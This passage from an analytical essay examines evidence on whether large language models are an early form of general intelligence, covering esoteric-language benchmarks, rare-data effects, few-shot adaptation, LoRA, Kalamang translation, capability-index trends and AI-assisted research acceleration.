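The model and the problems are the same, so the amount of public code cannot explain the change. The change resembles the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, but is larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages. Both models came out in February or early March 2026, so they are unlikely to have trained on the benchmark's published solutions.

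Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Its first program for adding two integers was 1,884 characters long and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program to generate Brainfuck, an approach the prompt had not suggested. The Python program names the memory cells, tracks the pointer, and has functions for copying, comparing and doing arithmetic digit by digit. It produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests, and Opus 4.6 used the same functions for later problems. In Whitespace, Opus 4.6 built such a generator before attempting the first problem, which avoided the difficulty of typing invisible characters.

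The cap mattered in the first study because a 24,500-character program could use up much of a 32,000-token response, leaving less room for reasoning. A shorter solution may well exist.

A sceptic can say that the agents never learned to write Brainfuck, but turned a rare problem into one in Python, a language as well covered as any. Sharma and colleagues found evidence for this when they made the agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The ban also took away the agents' command line, which may account for part of the drop. Allowing the agents to write programs that generated Brainfuck in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python restored most of the score, so they needed some familiar language to work from.

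This seems to me more like evidence of competence than an objection to it. Human programmers stopped writing machine code by hand for the same reason, and using a compiler isn't considered cheating. The trick also requires a correct grasp of the rare language, because the generator has to produce exactly the right symbols. Even with the ban, the two agents solved about a third of the problems, compared with 6% for the best model in the first study.

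Weaker models did much worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote down the strategy in plain words and gave it to three of them. In Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems both with and without this advice. When the researchers then supplied a small library of working helper functions, which contained no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 throughout. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini therefore gained little from a description of the method and needed someone else to write the helper functions.

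These differences hardly show on ordinary tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in popular Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and GPT-5.4 mini 73.0%. They averaged 99.7% and 32.5% across the four esoteric languages. The coverage explanation fits the smaller model tolerably well but the larger one badly, at least if it requires the training data to contain something close to the whole problem.

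This evidence has two limitations. First, the languages are rare, but the web still has Brainfuck tutorials and programs that generate Brainfuck. The second paper no longer claims that the languages lie outside the training distribution, only that mainstream ones are far more common. Second, programming is unusually easy to learn, because the rules fit on a page and the interpreter reports mistakes immediately. A rare craft or legal system gives no such feedback.

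Other groups have applied the same idea to languages that companies might use. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built tools that let a model search the documentation of Cangjie, a new general-purpose language, then try out code and check it. More training data still helps where developers can get it. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested models on two recently invented languages and found that further pre-training on the language brought the largest gains. In an earlier paper, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Sharma and Chopra report that examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples helped much less in Brainfuck and Whitespace, presumably because Pyth is closer to what the model already knows.

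GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on these 80 problems, so they can reveal little improvement in newer models. Neither of the two studies included a model released after spring 2026. Sharma and Chopra planned a first refresh for November 2026, with at least 40 unpublished problems and possibly a new language.

### Numbers and pictures

An earlier study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), found that rarity affected even skills that seemed common, such as arithmetic. The researchers counted how often each number occurred in the public training data of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then gave the model arithmetic problems. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23. On some tasks, the gap between the most frequent tenth of numbers and the least frequent tenth was more than 70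 points. Someone who knows how to multiply finds 23 and 24 about equally easy, so GPT-J was relying at least partly on familiar cases.

Leading models have largely overcome this weakness. In the 2024 *GSM-Symbolic* experiments, GPT-4o did as well on school arithmetic problems with new numbers as on the originals. A model that can run code doesn't have to do the multiplication itself. Rare procedures remained a problem for longer than rare numbers did, as GPT-4's trouble with base 9 showed.

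The best-known result for images comes from *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that learn from images and their captions. These models can sort photographs into categories without any labelled examples from the user, so their performance is called zero-shot. But they may have seen thousands of captioned pictures of each category in pre-training. The researchers counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five pre-training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count.

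A logarithmic relation means that each equal step in accuracy costs ten times as much data as the step before, if a step is what a tenfold increase buys. With invented numbers, suppose that

accuracy = 20% + 10 points × log₁₀(n / 100)

where n is the number of training pictures of a concept.

| Training pictures | Accuracy | Extra pictures for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | |
| 1,000 | 30% | 900 |
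| 10,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 900,000 |

Suppose a model's training data contains 100,000 pictures of a common bird and 100 of a rare one, and the model scores 50% on the common bird and 20% on the rare one. If the developer collects ten times as much web data, the scores rise to 60% and 30%, so the rare bird is still 30 points behind. On this account, scaling improves performance on every concept but does not close the gap between common and rare ones.

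The straight line must level off, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Once a model gets nearly all the common items right, more data can only help with the rare ones, and the gap closes. Something like this seems to have happened with facts in text. BLOOM's accuracy followed the same kind of line, but Gemini 3 Pro had stored Wikipedia's rarer facts almost as often as the common ones. Image models may not have got as far.

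### Rare events on the road

Automated driving is the standard example of a job where rare cases matter most. A car covers thousands of uneventful kilometres, and then there is a mattress on the motorway. Older systems needed labelled recordings of such events, and there are never enough. Proponents claim that large pre-trained models can fill the gap with general knowledge, because the web text and images used to train them already cover what a mattress is and what happens when a car hits one.

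In 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo published a useful test of how models handle rare driving situations. Its dataset contains about 12 hours of video, in some 4,000 segments, chosen to show situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time in everyday driving. A model has to plan the car's path for the next few seconds, and its score depends on human ratings of possible paths, from 0 to 10.

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) won that year's competition on the dataset with the system described in *Poutine*. They started from an ordinary vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it first on 83 hours of normal driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare situations, then on fewer than 500 frames for which people had rated possible paths. The final system scored 7.99. On a separate set of videos, the version not yet trained on the rated frames scored about 8.1, as did the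 human drivers' own paths.

Fewer than a hundred hours of driving is very little by industry standards, so the developer's saving is real, but the method still depends on rare data. Rare situations made up about 12% of the training hours, some 400 times their 0.03% share of everyday driving. *Poutine* needed few rare examples because Waymo had already searched a great deal of driving to collect them. If the 0.03% is a share of driving time, finding 12 hours of such material means searching at least 40,000 hours of recordings. A good score for a planned path on recorded video also doesn't show that a car would cope in traffic, where its own mistakes change what happens next.

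Training a model on new material, including rare cases, can also damage its existing abilities. Bi and colleagues warn of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, and use driving as one example. A driving model may fail to retain a situation it has already encountered, and so handle it no better the second time. They argue this without reporting measurements, but it is a serious concern for any system that developers mean to improve one rare event at a time.

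## How little data a model needs to learn a new task

The driving system in *Poutine* needed fewer than 500 rated frames for its last round of training. Proponents of the early-form claim cite results like this as evidence of the third property, adaptation from little data, and some compare it to human learning. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* says large models pick up unseen tasks from a description and a few examples "just like humans", and so calls them "a baby step" towards AGI. Whether the comparison with humans holds depends on how much of each task the model already knew.

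### What the examples in a prompt do

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting well known. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested the model with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit into its 2,048-token prompt, usually ten to a hundred.

A language model predicts how a text continues, and examples in the prompt only change the text it is continuing. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends on an English word, the most likely continuation is that word's French translation.

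| Test (% correct) | Instruction only | One example | Ten to a hundred | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (quiz) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (quiz) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| TriviaQA (quiz) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

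GPT-3 did well to beat the earlier systems on one of the three quizzes and come close on another, because those systems had been fine-tuned and could search 21 million documents.

Adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions. The examples were other questions with other answers, so they must have helped mainly by showing what kind of answer was wanted. Brown and colleagues suspect that the style of these questions was unfamiliar to the model. Similarly, without instructions or examples, a LAMBADA prompt doesn't show that the answer has to be a single word that ends the sentence. Several examples make this clear, though GPT-3 scored lower with one example than with none.

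Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation that nobody knew whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. They thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pre-training, but it seemed more likely to have learned from the prompt how to unscramble words or use a made-up word after reading its definition once. They added that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

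### Why changing a few numbers is enough

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so a company that wanted a hundred specialised versions of GPT-3 would have to store a hundred complete copies of 350 gigabytes each. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to store the original once and keep only a small correction for each task.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

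W = W₀ + B × A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, then B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. Together, B and A hold r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8.

| Rank of the correction | Numbers to train | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
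| 64 | 524,288 | 3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

A correction of rank 1 takes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds that much of one fixed pattern to its outputs. Rank 8 allows eight such adjustments. Hu and colleagues found that training only these small corrections usually matched full fine-tuning. On eight standard language tests, the older model RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 when they trained 0.8 million numbers, compared with 88.9 when others trained all 355 million. For GPT-3, the file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

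LoRA saves memory and storage, though somebody still has to run the whole 350-gigabyte model. It doesn't by itself reduce the number of examples a model needs, so it doesn't directly support Yuan and colleagues' claim that downstream tasks need much less data.

What LoRA does suggest is that a pre-trained model needs only a slight push to do a new task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already measured how slight. They trained a short list of d numbers, and a fixed random rule spread those numbers across all of the model's parameters:

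parameters = original parameters + random spread of (v₁, …, v_d)

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-large needed about 200 numbers, which fit into less than a kilobyte.

The 90% rule is generous. If full fine-tuning gets 85% right, then 76.5% counts as success, and guessing would get 50% on an evenly balanced yes-or-no task. Matching full fine-tuning might take many more parameters. The researchers also used the task's full set of some 3,700 training examples, so this method too reduces the number of trained parameters, not the amount of data.

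Their other experiment is more relevant to the claim that large models show an early form of general intelligence. They pre-trained a smaller version of RoBERTa from scratch. Every 10,000 steps, they measured how many numbers had to be adjusted to learn each of six tasks. The count kept falling, so pre-training was bringing the model closer to these tasks without using their data. The count was also lower for larger models.

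Aghajanyan and colleagues treat the short list as describing the task in terms of what the model already has. In Chollet's formula, the same observation counts against the model, because if a task needs only a kilobyte of correction, the model mostly held the solution beforehand. Both descriptions seem right. Ordinary language tasks have much in common, and a model that has learned what they share has a broad ability. But that ability came from pre-training, so the small correction afterwards is poor evidence of an ability to learn.

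### A thousand examples and a tenth of the labels

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known cases of adapting a model with little data. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning and no human ratings of the model's answers.

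Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of commercial systems. They judged LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, although GPT-4 had cost far more to prepare, and as good as or better than Google's Bard's in 58%. LIMA also beat a model trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. This explains why a smaller model improved little when given more examples of the same kind, but did improve with more varied questions. It also fits LIMA's results on kinds of request unlike any of its 1,000 examples. LIMA failed 20% of these, against 12% in the main sample, but there were only 20 such requests, so the difference could easily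 be chance.

If the hypothesis is right, LIMA shows how much a model gains from pre-training, but little about how fast it learns. Fine-tuning would have taught the model what kind of responses users want, using abilities it already had.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *INTERN* that their largest image model, with about a billion parameters, beat CLIP using 10% of the labelled examples for each new task, while CLIP used all of them. CLIP is OpenAI's model that learns from pictures and their captions.

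| Task (higher is better) | CLIP, 10% of the labels | CLIP, all the labels | INTERN, 10% of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images, average of 20 datasets | 75.0 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Finding objects | 78.4 | 83.6 | 89.8 |
| Outlining objects | 65.2 | 68.7 | 77.3 |

With INTERN too, the developer of an application labels less data because Shao and colleagues had already gathered so many labels of the same kinds. INTERN's 10 billion training samples included about 36 million images sorted into categories, 3 million with objects marked and 143,000 with objects outlined. By the team's own account, the label system covered almost every label that computer vision researchers were studying.

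The smaller INTERN experiments help separate the benefit of training on other tasks from the benefit of training on the same task. The networks all had the same design and used 10% of the data for outlining objects. A network pre-trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored 58.0. One pre-trained on INTERN's data for sorting and finding objects, but not for outlining them, scored 66.2. Adding INTERN's outlined images to the pre-training raised the score to 73.7. Roughly half of the gain came from other tasks and the rest from earlier training on the same task. The first half is evidence of generality, though outlining an object is closely related to finding it.

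### The whole bill

Adaptation looks much less data-efficient when you count all the data a model trained on. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which they call a weakness because it is far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 55 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 225 billion words, at three-quarters of a word per token, or about 4,000 times as many. LIMA's thousand examples, which were used only in the last step of training, contain about as many words as the child hears in five weeks. How much data a model needs therefore depends on whether we count only that last step or the whole process.

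Doubling or halving the child's 15,000 words hardly changes the comparison, but counting only words leaves out what a child sees and touches. If the eyes send the brain about a megabyte a second, ten years of twelve-hour days come to some 160 terabytes, against little more than one terabyte for GPT-3's text. Most of the child's data is repetitive, however, since one second of looking at a kitchen is much like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight cannot explain how children manage with billions fewer words than GPT-3.

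The comparison between children and models also omits evolution, which has shaped the brain children are born with over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network starts from random numbers. On one reading, pre-training corresponds to evolution and the prompt to childhood. Brown and colleagues describe learning in a similar way, with a slow outer loop during training and a fast inner loop inside the prompt. The fair comparison would then be between a child and a pre-trained model, and the 300 billion tokens would not count.

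The analogy has a weakness, because the human genome holds far less information than a large model. Its roughly 3 billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. Evolution can pass on instincts and good ways of learning, but the genome is too small to also hold the kind of knowledge found in a library. Pre-training passes on that knowledge as well, including the written results of mathematics, law and programming, which no child inherits.

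On the other reading, as in the coverage explanation, pre-training gives a model practice at the tasks it is later tested on. This fits GPT-3's performance on translation and trivia. It fits less well with GPT-3's use of made-up words, because the model could only have practised the general skill of reading a definition and applying it.

Neither reading can be right for every task. If a model handles a task whose content did not exist during its pre-training, hardly anyone would say it had already been trained for that task. The most informative experiments use such material.

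### A language from one book

Kalamang is a language with "virtually no web presence" (*Cartridges*, 2025), but a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues used the grammar to test whether a model could learn a language from scratch. They put it in the model's prompt with a word list and some example sentences, then asked for translations to and from English. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate by reading a grammar.

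Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book helped a model translate. They separated the grammatical explanations from the translated example sentences and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of the text, and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model of the time, one part or the other. They scored the translations out of 100 by how closely their letters and words overlapped with those of a correct translation.

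| What the prompt contained | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. The whole book did somewhat better for translating into Kalamang, but the gap nearly closed when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss. The explanations on their own helped a little. Scores were higher when more of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt, and after accounting for this, the explanations made no significant difference.

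So the model learned mostly from sentences paired with their translations and hardly applied the rules it had read. Aycock and colleagues point out that people tend to learn this kind of task better when someone explains the examples, and they tentatively conclude that models and people learn it differently.

They also fine-tuned a small translation program, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's sentences, which took an hour on one graphics chip. The program scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the entire book, though it did worse than Gemini when translating into English. So a narrow system that nobody would call an early form of general intelligence did about as well as Gemini in one of the two directions.

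The test is harsh on the model in some respects. It has only 100 sentences. The grammar is written for linguists and explains theory more than how to say things. The scoring rewards the right words, which come from examples, more than the right endings, which might come from rules. In a different task, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled copy. Adding a list of the language's standard features, such as its word order, to the examples helped more than the whole book did.

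The coding agents that learned esoteric programming languages from a reference card could test their work, whereas Gemini got no feedback on its Kalamang sentences. The agents were also much stronger models. Aycock and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about a 2024 model without feedback, but it may not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

### Reading a fact and remembering it

A model keeps what it learns from a prompt only if someone changes its parameters, and learning this way is surprisingly rigid.

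Anyone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed that film. Berglund and colleagues had found that models often cannot do this after fine-tuning, a failure they named the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same facts. They gave 3,600 statements about invented celebrities to Gemini 1.5 Flash, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt, then described a celebrity and had the model choose among four names.

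With the statements in the prompt, the model answered nearly every question correctly. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, although guessing would have given 25%. It had learned which words follow which, and only in one direction, so it kept choosing names it had seen after a description during training, whether or not they fitted.

Lampinen and colleagues then built a small invented world. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that pre-training could not help with the vocabulary. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". From 2,200 short articles about this world, the model had to draw conclusions, for instance that gruds are warm-blooded because abmes are.

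- Reading in the prompt beat fine-tuning again, though by a smaller margin.
- Fine-tuning did manage some reversals here, probably because other articles supported the same conclusion by another route.
- Both methods struggled when the articles gave only one fact about a category, namely which larger group it belonged to, and the test asked for everything that followed.

These results count against the idea that in-context learning only looks up stored answers, because the model had no stored answers about gruds and still reasoned about them. The forms of reasoning were familiar, since a model trained on a great deal of English has seen many statements reversed. In the prompt, it applied old methods to new facts, as GPT-4 did with base 9. The researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it, so the model could not reason step by step. A reasoning model of 2026 would probably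 do better on the hardest questions.

They also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the training material in its prompt and write down rephrasings, reversals and other statements that followed from it, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked as well as giving the model the material in its prompt, and in many cases better. But the model still draws the conclusions from the prompt, and fine-tuning only makes them permanent.

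### Learning one thing after another

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time without losing the old ones. People do this all their lives, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for the memory it requires. Studies of adaptation from little data show why this ability is hard to add. Models can learn flexibly from a prompt, but that learning doesn't last. The effects of fine-tuning do last, but they generalise less well, and the process can damage what the model knew before.

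LoRA avoids the damage by leaving the original matrix W₀ unchanged, but it doesn't solve the problem. An engineer can quickly switch tasks by subtracting one correction and adding another, and a hundred corrections for GPT-3 take up only about 3.5 gigabytes. The result, though, is a hundred specialised models that share a base, and none can use what another has learned. A general learner would need to have all those skills available at once. Hu and colleagues also mention that it isn't straightforward to serve requests for different tasks in a single batch.

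INTERN is more encouraging. Shao and colleagues took a network that could already classify and locate objects and trained it to outline them too, and its scores on the two older tasks did not change. But they added a task only once, and they used three related visual tasks and large labelled datasets, whereas an employee learns hundreds of small things in a year, most of them from a single remark.

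More recent work tries to help models retain what they learn from a text. *Cartridges* trains a compact substitute for a long document, so that a model need not process the whole document again for each question. *SIEVE* (2026) aims to store a text's content in the model's parameters using little data. Both use Kalamang as a test. In *SIEVE*, the model gets about 50,000 tokens from the grammar, mostly a grammar table and word lists, together with some 375 sentence pairs, and is compared with a model that has the same material in its prompt. This is the right comparison, because matching the prompted model would mean that the knowledge had become permanent without any loss of flexibility. Learning Kalamang alone isn't continual learning, which would require a model to learn a second language and a third and still know the first.

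A developer could test whether Ng is right to call reinforcement learning piecemeal by measuring how much practice on one task helps a model learn another. Suppose that a model needs 10,000 practice runs to learn to book flights on an unfamiliar website, but only 2,000 if it has first practised booking hotels. The earlier practice has then cut the number of runs needed by 80%. If this saving grew with each new training environment, and extended to tasks as different from booking hotels as reading an X-ray, developers would be teaching the model to learn. Each new skill would need about as much practice as the last if the saving stayed near zero for all but closely related tasks.

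None of the studies in this section trained a model by reinforcement learning, so they do not settle which is closer to the truth. LIMA found that varied examples helped more than numerous ones, which gives some reason to expect that varied practice matters. The two models that did well on ARC Prize's grid puzzles but badly on its games suggest that narrow practice may transfer little to other tasks.

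## Whether an early form would grow into full general intelligence

Even if large models have part of general intelligence, it is unclear whether more work of the same kind will produce the rest. People who call the models "embryonic" are usually predicting that it will. High scores today support that prediction only if the methods that produced them can also produce what is missing.

### The first-step fallacy

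The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of assuming that an early form of intelligence would grow into the full one. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and discussed it again in 2012 in *A History of First Step Fallacies*. The fallacy is the belief that researchers have been moving along a single line towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, but climbing can take it only to the top of the tree and teaches it nothing that would help to build a rocket.

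The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), shortly before the Beijing roadmap appeared. She describes the mistake as believing that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, each of which somebody had called a step, or a first step, towards something larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the obstacle that researchers keep running into.

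GPT-3 fits her description less well than the other two. Deep Blue could only play chess, but the case for GPT-3 rested on its breadth, so a defender can deny that it was narrow. Dreyfus's wording is harder to rebut, because a system can be broad and still be built with methods that will stop yielding progress.

Inferring from early progress that general intelligence will follow is a fallacy, but this doesn't show that large models can't reach it. Critics who have tried to predict the limits of AI have a mixed record. In 1968, Papert made fun of Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do.

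### The reply from scaling

Defenders of the prediction answer that large models, unlike Deep Blue, have gained new kinds of ability as developers scaled them up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in much the same way as the far smaller GPT-2, and GPT-3 proved capable of in-context learning, which nobody had programmed. If scaling up the same training method keeps producing such abilities, it is reasonable to expect more from the next, larger model, at least until the gains shrink.

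Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases a similar argument on a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks. He infers that AI systems will probably improve "a lot faster than people expect".

Epoch AI fixes the scale of the index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5 150. On that scale the best model went from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), a rise of about twice the distance between the two reference models. Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, which moves GPT-4 slightly, has these among the record-holders:

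| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The record score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4 and then rose quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Since the speed-up, the pace has been steady. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. Astra scored 167, which is slightly higher but well within the margin of error.

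The index's earlier trend has predicted its later values quite well, at least over a few months. This is evidence against the view that progress would stall in 2025 or 2026. It is weaker evidence about where the trend leads, since steady progress can stop when an approach reaches its limit. Models could also completely lack an ability that no benchmark covers, and the index would look the same.

### Which methods did the work

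Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The study fitted each curve to earlier models and checked how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

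Epoch AI's later figures, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, allow a rough estimate of how much reasoning contributed. If the slower trend had continued from February 2025, it would have reached about 145 by September 2026. Astra scored 167, so a little over half of the 41-point rise since GPT-4 was beyond what the older trend would have produced. This is only a guess, because models without reasoning might have improved faster if companies had kept putting their main effort into them, and some of the newer models' gains may come from better pre-training.

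Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the same pre-trained network as its ordinary model V3, and released the two less than a month apart. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7. Non-reasoning models took about a year to improve by that much, and R1 did so without new pre-training.

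It is harder to say which feature of reasoning models helped. Within a few months, companies began to use more computing power for each answer, do more reinforcement learning and have models write out long chains of reasoning, so the trend lines can't separate their effects. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), but doesn't say how much each contributed.

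The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study suggests that practice is part of the answer. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. However, the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Progress did speed up on the other three measures, which consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model if it is correct.

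Memory and tools in the harness also contribute to a model's performance. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with the version that preserves the model's train of thought.

Pre-training is still important. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so the model learns little unless some attempts succeed, and a network that had never read any text would hardly ever write a working program. But researchers had to add methods to the early form rather than simply let it grow, and they did so when pre-training alone was giving slower gains. The record therefore supports the forecast that researchers will keep finding methods to add. That forecast depends on their inventiveness as much as on large models.

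Some observers suspect that the additions gave a one-time lift. Matheus Popst suggested in a comment on the Alignment Forum that companies were scaling up methods that started from a very low base but would become expensive to scale further. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw this pattern in another measure, with progress speeding up under reinforcement learning and returning to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3. The index doesn't show such a return yet. Its line has stayed straight in the two years since the first reasoning models, though a lift could last longer than that.

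### Models that help to build their successors

Another possible cause is AI itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this.

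Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though the company called this number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and four-fifths of the increase came from AI, then without AI Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period came after the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so this would be a second acceleration. Popst pointed out that the first began at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers, so the two must have different causes.

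The second acceleration doesn't show in Epoch AI's straight line because METR included models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that with public models alone one could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Anthropic's Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

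Outsiders cannot check the finding. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the cuts make the work harder to verify, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

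If METR is right, "embryonic" is a little less misleading than it was in 2022, because models now do some of the work of producing the next ones, mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Lasting memory and learning on the job

Faster progress helps only if it extends to the abilities that models lack. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the ten-ability definition under which GPT-5 scored 57% and sorted the gaps by the kind of advance each required: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the pre-trained transformer. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would deal with vision, hearing, speed and invented facts, and that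 only lasting memory needed a breakthrough.

They have been right about some of this so far. In October 2025 they listed grid puzzles like those of ARC-AGI among the remaining weaknesses, and blamed poor perception more than poor reasoning. The best model now solves nearly all the puzzles in the second, harder ARC-AGI set.

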